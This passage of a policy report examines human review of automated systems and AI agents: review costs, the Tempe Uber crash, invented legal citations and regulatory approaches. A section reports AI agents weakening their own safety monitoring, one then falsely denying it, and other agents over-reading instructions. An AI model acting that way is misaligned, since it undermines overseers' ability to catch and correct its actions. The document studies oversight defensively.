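| Two people separately review every change | 70,000 | 12,600 | 14.3 | $756,000 |
| One person reviews only major changes | 2,800 | 504 | 0.6 | about $30,000 |

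If the agents doubled the number of changes, as happened at Spotify, the first policy would need as many people as the third does now.

Understaffing would quickly add to delays like those in Yu and colleagues' GitHub records. With six reviewers instead of 7.2, about 5,700 changes would be waiting after a year, roughly ten weeks' work. The reviewers could avoid this backlog by spending nine minutes on each change instead of 10.8. Managers would notice a ten-week queue but probably not that each review was about two minutes shorter, so a fixed number of reviewers creates pressure to skim.

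### When expensive review is still cheap

The opposing argument is that $378,000 is small compared with the cost of one disaster. The FCA traced 24 percent of firms' high-severity incidents in 2019 to changes, although changes caused only 7.4 percent of the incidents that reached customers. Incidents caused by changes therefore tend to be severe. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. This is also a correlation, but it supports the case for controls.

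Whether reviewing everything pays for itself depends on how often reviewers catch bad changes, as well as on how large the loss could be. Suppose the bank faces a 5 percent chance each year that a bad change will cost it $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million a year. If reviewers would catch that change 39 percent of the time, the share of hidden defects that participants repaired in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, reviewing everything saves $390,000 a year, just enough to cover its cost. If they would catch it 14 percent of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, it saves only $140,000, which is less than it costs.

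Reviewing only major changes looks like better value, but major changes caused only about 19 percent of the incidents in the FCA's data, because ordinary changes were far more numerous. If major changes also caused 19 percent of disasters, reviewing them at the 39 percent catch rate would save about $74,000 and cost $30,000. Reviewing the rest would save $316,000 and cost $348,000, so it would pay for itself if the potential loss were slightly larger. The incident counts also come from firms that already had controls in place, and unreviewed changes by agents could fail more often.

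Settling the matter would require measuring what reviewers catch and how much damage the missed errors do. A company could randomly assign low-risk changes to human review or to automated checks alone, and compare failures, reviewing time and delay. That wouldn't work for disasters, which are too rare. If a bank has a 5 percent chance of a disaster each year, observing 20 would take about 400 years of records from one bank, or ten years from 40 banks.

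For rare losses, companies could measure what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch, and regulators could estimate the losses from pooled records of real incidents. The FCA has already collected data on more than a million changes. A new collection would need to record who reviewed each change, how long they spent, what they rejected and why, and what each failure cost. The rejections matter most, because without them a disaster that a reviewer prevented would appear in the records only as a delay.

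## Incidents in which a person was supposed to check

An incident report can describe a failed check step by step, often using video, logs and sworn statements. It can't show how often such checks fail, because people rarely write one when a reviewer stops a mistake. Suppose two companies each publish ten reports of harmful actions that a reviewer approved. In the same period, reviewers stopped 990 other harmful actions at the first company and ten at the second. The reviewers caught 99 percent of harmful actions at the first company and 50 percent at the second, but the two sets of reports could look the same.

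### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat as a human on the loop. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet.

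The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but did not recognise her as a pedestrian |
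| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and held back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

The system classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the system could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over, so the design relied on the operator most when she had almost no time left.

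The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. This operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

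The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds when the system warned her that it was disengaging. She could respond to a prompt but was not looking for problems the system did not flag. Students in Skitka's cockpit experiment similarly missed events that their aid did not announce.

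The board also criticised Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second person in each car because a new tablet made note-taking easier. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even with so few reviews, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule in less than a year, so Uber knew that the rule was not enough.

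Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

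When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and left the factory braking on. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. One crash can't show which of these changes would have prevented it. The experiments on two-person crews found no clear benefit from the second person, so the braking and the alerts seem more dependable.

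### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. In many US courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that in 2023 a federal judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case drew wide attention, so later filings test how well a widely known duty works by itself.

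One such filing came in January 2026, in a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The judge, Lori Will, described it in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief. Five days after he filed it, opposing lawyers told the court that it contained made-up citations, quotations and legal propositions. The next day he admitted that he had not verified the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version.

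The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited a real 2002 decision for a principle that the decision does not contain. Someone who checked only whether the case existed would have missed the error. The lawyer then complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations, and that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal or an AI program.

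The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, an account of the final ruling by the commentator Brinsa. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the citations himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but didn't order more training, because he already led the firm's training.

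### How many cases there are

The most widely used count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out the larger number of fake citations that no court discussed. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

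National counts have similar limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), run by a barrister, had reached 100 cases by October, including suspected ones.

Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US cases, 885 of them involving people who represented themselves. *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) points out that these people often lack access to commercial legal databases and may not know that AI can invent cases. A duty to verify does little for someone who doesn't know how to verify. The 587 cases involving lawyers are a better test of the duty, because lawyers have the training and usually the tools. Their failures suggest that a duty can be insufficient even when the person is able to carry it out.

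### What sanctions seem to have changed

Sanctions did not stop the early growth. By Vaquill AI's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In February 2026, a US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and pleas from judges. But lawyers' use of AI was growing too, so without sanctions there might have been even more cases.

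The number has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Courts can take months to rule on a filing, as in the Delaware case, so some of the latest fall may disappear as more decisions come in.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which would mean that checking became less necessary, not that people did more of it. But *Commit or Abstain* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, so the study doesn't rule out improvement in 2026. Fear of sanctions could also have contributed, and these counts can't separate the two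 causes.

It is also unclear whether lawyers who get caught are now more likely to be penalized. *Who Checks the Citations* reports that courts have imposed harsher sanctions because lighter ones had not deterred people, but apply them unevenly. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, counts 97 monetary sanctions in 524 US cases in 2025, and 58 in 668 cases in 2026 up to late July. The share with a monetary sanction fell from 19 to 9 percent. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a penalty, and courts may be more lenient with people who have no lawyer.

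Some of the larger penalties go to those who find the errors, which gives opponents a reason to check. In one New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Courts are also more lenient with lawyers who are honest once the errors are found. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

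Several jurisdictions are making this duty more explicit. California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring people who sign filings to state that their citations are not fabricated. The Delaware lawyer already knew that he had to verify his citations, so a more explicit rule might not have helped. Requiring him to attach a copy of each cited page would at least have made someone open the decisions.

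### Agents that treat an instruction as approval

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

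In these cases, the person who gave the instruction never had a separate chance to accept or refuse the change to the monitoring. A more careful reviewer would not have fixed this failure, unlike an inattentive click on an approval prompt. As in Anthropic's example of the agent that deleted shared branches, the agent read more into a person's words than the person may have meant. Weakening the monitoring does further damage because it can also hide later actions from the people who are supposed to catch them.

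A company could reduce this risk by requiring each change to monitoring to be named and approved in a separate request, and by denying agents the access to make such changes themselves. This is consistent with the six cyber security agencies' advice not to let agents decide when they need approval. The account covers only two cases and comes from the company that built the agents, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

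### Checks that prevented harm

Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In one, an oncoming car entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator probably prevented a much worse collision, but the event is on the list only because the car hit something. Operators told the board that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The list would not include cases in which an operator braked in time to avoid hitting one of them.

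Uber had a way to record some of these successes, because the tablet let operators mark a situation as critical after a takeover. Comparing the number of those marks with the number of dangerous situations that operators missed would have been a first step towards a catch rate.

The Delaware case also includes a successful check. The opposing lawyers warned the judge six days before she ruled on the dispute, so she could disregard the invented material. She still ruled for the plaintiffs, which suggests that their case did not depend on that material. Without the warning, she might have repeated a false statement of law that other courts would later cite.

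The opponents found the mistakes that the lawyer, his junior colleague and the paralegal had missed. They had a strong reason to look, and they compared the brief with the actual decisions. This protection is weaker if both sides use AI carelessly. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case for that reason. The opponents' check also came after the mistakes had reached the court, whereas an agent that deletes files or sends a payment may not leave time for anyone to object.

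### What the failures share, and who takes the blame

In both Tempe and Delaware, the person responsible for the check was able to do it. The board ruled out the operator's training and experience as factors in the crash, and the lawyer could have read the decisions he cited, so skill loss doesn't explain either failure. The evidence was also available, since the road was lit and the decisions were published. Both organisations had a written rule requiring the check, but neither made sure the person had done it before the car drove on or the brief went to court. The operator could also believe that the system, which had worked on 73 earlier trips, would catch a mistake, and the lawyer could believe that a colleague's review would.

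Some critics argue that a nominal reviewer, responsible for catching errors but with little realistic chance of doing so, mainly serves to absorb blame. Tempe is their best example. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," one prosecutor told the judge, according to Newsday. The operator's lawyer answered that, with nobody else in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

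In *Death By Uber 4*, Green makes a similar objection to the safety board's report. The board treats a loss of vigilance as the expected result of so many uneventful trips, then names the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and lists Uber's failures as contributing factors. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in that situation. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the 0.2 seconds after the alarm, but an operator watching the road, as the job required, would have had several seconds to respond.

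The operator took only part of the blame. The board criticised Uber at length, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona. The operator had also broken a rule she knew about. But only she received a criminal penalty, although Uber had designed her job, taken her colleague out of the car and seldom checked whether she was watching the road.

The lawyer in Delaware is a weaker example, because he had chosen the tool, controlled the brief and could have delayed filing it. The court spared his firm because it had a policy and a training programme. This encourages firms to adopt such safeguards, but a written instruction to check can also shift liability from the firm to the employee even if it doesn't prevent the error. In Canada, National Magazine (2026) complains that every institutional response to invented citations has targeted the people using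 AI rather than the companies that sell it.

Courts sometimes consider whether a reviewer had a fair chance to check the work. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

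To judge fairly whether someone is to blame, we need to know how other people perform in the same role. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that dismissed one of them for approving such a command would probably hire a replacement who would do the same. If testers had approved only 2 percent, it would be more reasonable to ask what that person did wrong. Uber could have compared its operators before the crash by regularly reviewing a random sample of the recordings it already had.

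## How regulators and standards bodies deal with thin evidence

Regulators have to decide what to require of human reviewers, usually without knowing what share of errors a typical reviewer catches. They have dealt with this in five ways: stating a goal and leaving the method open, revising guidance often, postponing duties, asking companies for evidence, and telling organisations to test their own oversight. Most regulators combine several of these. The approaches differ in who bears the risk if the regulator is wrong. A vague goal leaves companies at risk of building something that an inspector later rejects, while postponing a duty shifts the risk to the people whose applications or claims the system handles in the meantime.

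### The EU states the goal first

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, such as notice anomalies and override an output, but it does not specify how a company can show that they can do it. Harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from European standards bodies (mainly CEN and CENELEC), are supposed to supply the methods. Once the EU has published the reference of such a standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A company may use another method, but it must then justify that method.

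This division of labour is sensible, because legislators can't foresee every kind of system. A stop button makes sense for a factory robot but does little about an agent that has already sent an email. Experts can also revise a standard without amending the law. But they still have to decide whether to standardise the process or the result, a question the legislators avoided.

A process standard could require a company to appoint an overseer, train them and keep records. An inspector can check all this easily, but the overseer could still miss every error. A standard for results could require overseers to catch, say, 70 percent of planted errors, but that figure means little unless the standard also specifies how hard the errors are to find. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment repaired some hidden defects far more often than others, so a company could pass by planting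 easy ones.

Gaube and colleagues also warn that compliance criteria for oversight are hard to make measurable. They offer a template in which an organisation writes down what its overseers are for, what information and authority they have, and how they decide when to step in. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding this before a system goes live is useful and takes only some staff time. However, the researchers tested only whether the template was practical, not whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

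Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as hiring. Enforcing Article 14 without an agreed method would have left companies guessing what an inspector would accept. But because of the delay, a job applicant whom a system wrongly rejects in 2027 may get no benefit from Article 14. The extra time will improve the evidence only if somebody uses it to measure which errors overseers catch, and the postponement doesn't require anyone to do that.

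### Singapore revises often

Singapore can move faster because its framework is voluntary and IMDA can update it without a new law. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, and it invites more feedback and case studies in an annex. Its list of changes includes new practices to counter automation bias, such as monitoring override rates and response times.

IMDA cites no study for that advice, though it does cite sources for some of the surrounding points. It refers readers to a report by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, for more examples of when to involve people. It also cites Anthropic's research to support its warning that an agent's written reasoning may not explain what the agent did.

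The case studies are a different kind of evidence because they describe what companies have built. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to watch for candidates whom its agents may misjudge, such as people with unconventional careers. Tencent's case study explains how the company's coding agent asks for permission. Neither case study reports what share of the agents' mistakes people catch.

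Companies know a lot about what is workable, so IMDA has good reason to consult them. They will notice if a checkpoint annoys staff or delays orders, but they are much less likely to notice that reviewers are missing errors. Those that do have little reason to volunteer it for a government publication.

The main changes in version 1.5 of IMDA's framework are all additions, refinements or updates. IMDA doesn't report removing any advice because it failed. Four months is a short time to find out whether advice works, but frequent revision can make a framework longer without making it better. To know which advice to remove, IMDA would need companies to report results as well as practices.

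### How much an override rate can reveal

IMDA warns that a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, but the rate may also be low because the agent rarely errs. If an agent errs in 1 percent of its actions, a perfect reviewer would override only that 1 percent, and would have about a 13 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of finding nothing to override in 200 reviews.

This table extends the calculation to other agents and reviewers. It assumes that errors are independent and that reviewers raise no false alarms. The 14 percent catch rate is roughly what Anthropic's testers achieved with dangerous commands.

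| Share of the agent's actions that are wrong | Chance of no rejections in 200 reviews, if the reviewer catches every error | If the reviewer catches half | If the reviewer catches 14 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 25% |
| 1% | 13% | 37% | 76% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 82% | 95% |

The override rate is a useful indicator when an agent makes many errors. If 5 percent of its actions are wrong and a reviewer has approved 200 in a row, the reviewer is almost certainly missing errors. If only 0.2 percent are wrong, most perfect reviewers would also have approved all 200, so an auditor would learn almost nothing. The override rate is therefore less informative as agents improve, which is a problem because people tend to miss rare errors.

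The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to reviewers' attention. X0PA uses recruiters' overrides to refine its system. If recruiters unfairly rejected applicants with career gaps, the system could learn to rank those applicants lower. The recruiters would then have less to override, and an auditor might suspect rubber-stamping when the real problem was that the system had learned their prejudice.

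Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who draw from the same queue. If a company assigns requests at random, each reviewer should see about the same share of errors over time. A reviewer who rejects far fewer requests than their colleagues is either missing more errors or raising fewer false alarms, and a manager can check a sample of the decisions to find out which. IMDA's suggestion to look for reviewers who deviate from the norm makes sense under random assignment. Without it, a senior reviewer who gets all the difficult cases would deviate because of their caseload.

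Response times have similar limits. A person who approves a complicated plan in two seconds has not read it, so very short times are worth investigating. But staff who know that managers track response times can open a request, do something else for a minute and then approve it.

### What a seeded test adds

In a seeded test, the auditor knows the right answers, so the result doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Suppose a company plants 40 wrong actions among 4,000 real ones, and a reviewer rejects 24 of the 40. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 45 to 74 percent. This estimate is imprecise but enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 14 percent.

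An equally precise estimate from natural errors would also need about 40 errors. If the agent errs 1 percent of the time, someone better at spotting errors than the original reviewer would have to re-examine about 4,000 decisions to find that many. Reviewing 40 planted actions at 20 seconds each takes the reviewer about 13 minutes. Most of the work is in writing convincing ones.

The planted actions should stay rare, because a reviewer would probably catch more of them if errors were common. Adding 40 to 4,000 actions raises the share of wrong actions from 1 to about 2 percent, while adding 40 to 200 would raise it to more than 17 percent. The auditor should also include actions that someone has confirmed to be harmless, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The software must not carry out a planted action, even if the reviewer approves it.

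A seeded test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error its designers planted. A reviewer might catch every suspicious payment but miss a file sent to the wrong customer. Companies that run their own tests can also get flattering results if the tests are easy. A regulator or industry body could make results more comparable by supplying some of the planted errors or inspecting a sample of them.

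Companies may also be reluctant to test their reviewers. If a company finds that its reviewers catch 14 percent of dangerous actions, an injured customer's lawyer could use that finding against it. Regulators who want honest tests may need to treat a bad result more leniently when the company reports it and acts on it.

### NIST asks before it writes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began by asking for evidence. On 8 January 2026, its AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026). In a notice about the request, NIST (2026) encouraged people to send concrete examples and case studies, and said the responses would inform voluntary guidelines. Responses were due by 9 March.

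In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive responses. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Several companies wanted human approval for consequential actions, with more oversight as the agent's autonomy and the stakes increase. Docusign, an electronic signature company, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. Trade associations wanted any guidance to be voluntary and to avoid prescribing methods.

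The three AI companies whose views on approvals attracted the most attention broadly agreed. In its response, Anthropic (2026) called approval of individual actions an important backstop but warned of approval fatigue when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It wanted oversight to shift towards reviewing plans, having agents ask when uncertain, and flagging irreversible actions. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

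Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, made a similar case in its response. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly adapted version of that response, counts human confirmation among the most mature protections for agents, along with fixed rules about which tools an agent may use. "Mature" here means that companies already use these protections widely. The paper also warns of approval fatigue, so a protection can be mature in this sense without working well.

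They propose three remedies:

- Users set a risk threshold, and the agent asks only when an action exceeds it.
- The agent learns from past approvals when it needs to ask.
- Users get periodic summaries of what the agent did and what risks it took.

Later research has made the weaknesses of both approvals and summaries clearer. Participants in Yan's study approved most overreaching requests even after setting their own rules. Salerno and colleagues point out that approvals people give when tired or rushed are a poor guide to what they want. Summaries interrupt people less, but they arrive only after the agent has made a payment or deleted something.

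Academic researchers differ from the companies in emphasis. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, written for an association of computing research organisations, treat high-stakes actions without immediate human approval as a vulnerability. The two positions are compatible, since all three companies would still ask about high-stakes actions. They disagree about what counts as high stakes and how many approvals a person can give before the approvals become meaningless.

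### What the answers were worth as evidence

The companies' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all companies that sell agents benefit when agents are interrupted less. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that no single group of firms could easily capture the process, since the responses came from many parts of the industry, including model developers, cloud providers and sellers of identity software. That range is reassuring about technical choices on which these firms compete, but less so about approval prompts, which few of them have a reason to defend. Docusign may be an exception, because more checkpoints would suit its business.

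The responses also included little data on what reviewers catch. Li and colleagues described fatigue as a risk and called for research on it. Anthropic relied mostly on its usage records and concluded that oversight had shifted rather than decreased, but those records don't show how many harmful actions people stopped.

Anthropic also reported that 16.4 percent of Claude's turns on the most complex tasks included a request for clarification, more than twice the rate on the simplest. This suggests that Claude can detect some of its own uncertainty. It doesn't show that the requests are about the right things, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

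Anthropic published the best evidence on the subject, its comparison of testers and the classifier, in August, five months after the deadline. A regulator that asks once gets only what companies know at the time and are willing to share. A standing request, or a duty to report test results, would also have obtained the August figures.

Anthropic urged NIST to favour measurement and information sharing over technical mandates, because a required design might become outdated before anyone knew which designs work best. It also wanted more companies to publish how people use their agents, with shared definitions so that the results are comparable, and said governments could build expectations about measurement into regulation where appropriate. For human review, a rule could let companies choose the form of oversight but require them to report a catch rate. Such a rule would be as flexible as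 Article 14 of the EU AI Act but much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

### What NIST has issued since

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents create new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security practices need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The summary is a useful record of opinion, but counting how many respondents hold an opinion doesn't make it stronger evidence.

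*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists two related NIST publications, a March report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release and a February concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre.

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published more practical advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They call the systems it covers "super intelligence". Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. The agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge.

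The document addresses a gap that Anthropic had described in March. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Nobody attacked the system and the agent used only the access it had, so the case doesn't fit well with NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which depends on someone acting without lawful authority. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft raised the same problem.

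NIST, NSA and CISA define a new category, the control incident. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures meant to ensure human oversight. An agent that switched off its own monitoring would be a clear example, unless its operator had told it to. That exception can matter a lot, as in OpenAI's two cases, where agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. The deleted emails might fall outside the definition, because the agent was following an instruction as it understood it.

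One of the ten practices is to validate and secure the monitors that watch for unexpected activity. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. Both rest on the idea that an organisation shouldn't assume a safeguard works just because it exists. A company that applied the same idea to its human reviewers would test them by planting known errors in the work they review.

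Voluntary advice can become a benchmark for courts and buyers, and Wallsten and Oh Lam expect insurers to use NIST's standards too. Weakly supported advice is therefore riskier than it looks. If a court came to treat a healthy override rate as a sign of diligence, companies would have a reason to maintain one, and a reviewer can do that by rejecting a few harmless requests each week.

Wallsten and Oh Lam add that the cost of complying falls more heavily on small firms. A trade group for app developers warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut smaller ones out. Seeded tests raise the same concern, because a bank can employ people to write the planted errors, but a five-person company would probably need a ready-made set.

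### Uneven evidence and earned autonomy

Experts from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus and its companion report on managing the risks of agents, which appeared in July. The companion report sets out ten principles and concludes that the practices and evidence behind them vary considerably in maturity. Companies can already use tools for the principles that come from established security engineering. Other principles, especially those for multi-agent systems and for the outside tools that agents rely on, are still being researched.

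Agreement on human oversight has run well ahead of knowledge about whether it works. Governments in several regions already call for it, and the large agent platforms have built similar ways for agents to pause and ask for human input. Yet the companion report finds that the industry's own evidence already shows strain when people must approve each action. It names research on how people use and oversee agents after release as a key priority.

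The proposed response is graduated autonomy, in which a company relaxes approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This is attractive because it ties permission to a track record, but the easiest source for that record is the decisions of the agent's human reviewers.

If an agent gets 5 percent of its actions wrong, and its reviewers catch 14 percent of those errors and raise no false alarms, they reject 0.7 percent of its actions. A company that counts every approved action as correct would conclude that the agent is right 99.3 percent of the time, and might relax its approval requirements. Inattentive reviewers would make the agent look safer than careful ones would, so it would gain autonomy faster. To avoid this, the company has to judge the agent by a more thoroughly checked sample of its work, or by outcomes such as complaints and reversed payments.

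### Should proof come first?

The strictest proposal comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which predates today's agents. In it, the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, according to the evidence he reviewed, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. Gaube and colleagues cite Green on this danger, which they call an illusion of control.

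The second flaw means that a weak check can be worse than none. Suppose an agency would let an agent decide 1,000 benefit claims a month by itself, but 10,000 if an official approves each decision. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, the agent makes 10 errors a month by itself. At 10,000 claims it makes 100, and an official who catches 14 percent lets 86 through. The official would have to catch more than 90 percent for the total to fall below 10. Deciding ten times as many claims also helps claimants, so the additional errors don't by themselves make the expansion wrong, but they do show that the agency shouldn't treat the approval step as the reason it is safe.

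Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that empirical evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Critics can object that waiting for proof leaves people unprotected. This only partly applies to the full proposal, under which an agency can't use the algorithm without the evidence, so there is no running system to protect people from. The objection is stronger if a government adopts only half of the idea, dropping the oversight requirement for lack of evidence but letting the algorithm continue. It also applies to companies, which have already given agents access to their files and accounts without seeking approval. A regulator that waited for proof there would remove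 a weak safeguard from systems already in use.

Delay can also harm people when the algorithm is good. In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers, but the main results came almost five years after the first screenings. If an agency had to wait that long for evidence about an AI agent, the vendor would have replaced the product long before the results arrived.

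How much proof an agency needs depends on what it is deciding. A randomised trial of outcomes is the right standard for a screening programme that will run for decades. For an official who approves an agent's decisions on benefit claims, a seeded test, which plants known errors among those decisions, could give a rough catch rate within weeks, and the agency could repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model. The test would show whether the official catches most of the planted errors or hardly any, which the agency ought to know before it relies on that official to make the system safe. It would not show whether claimants are better off overall.
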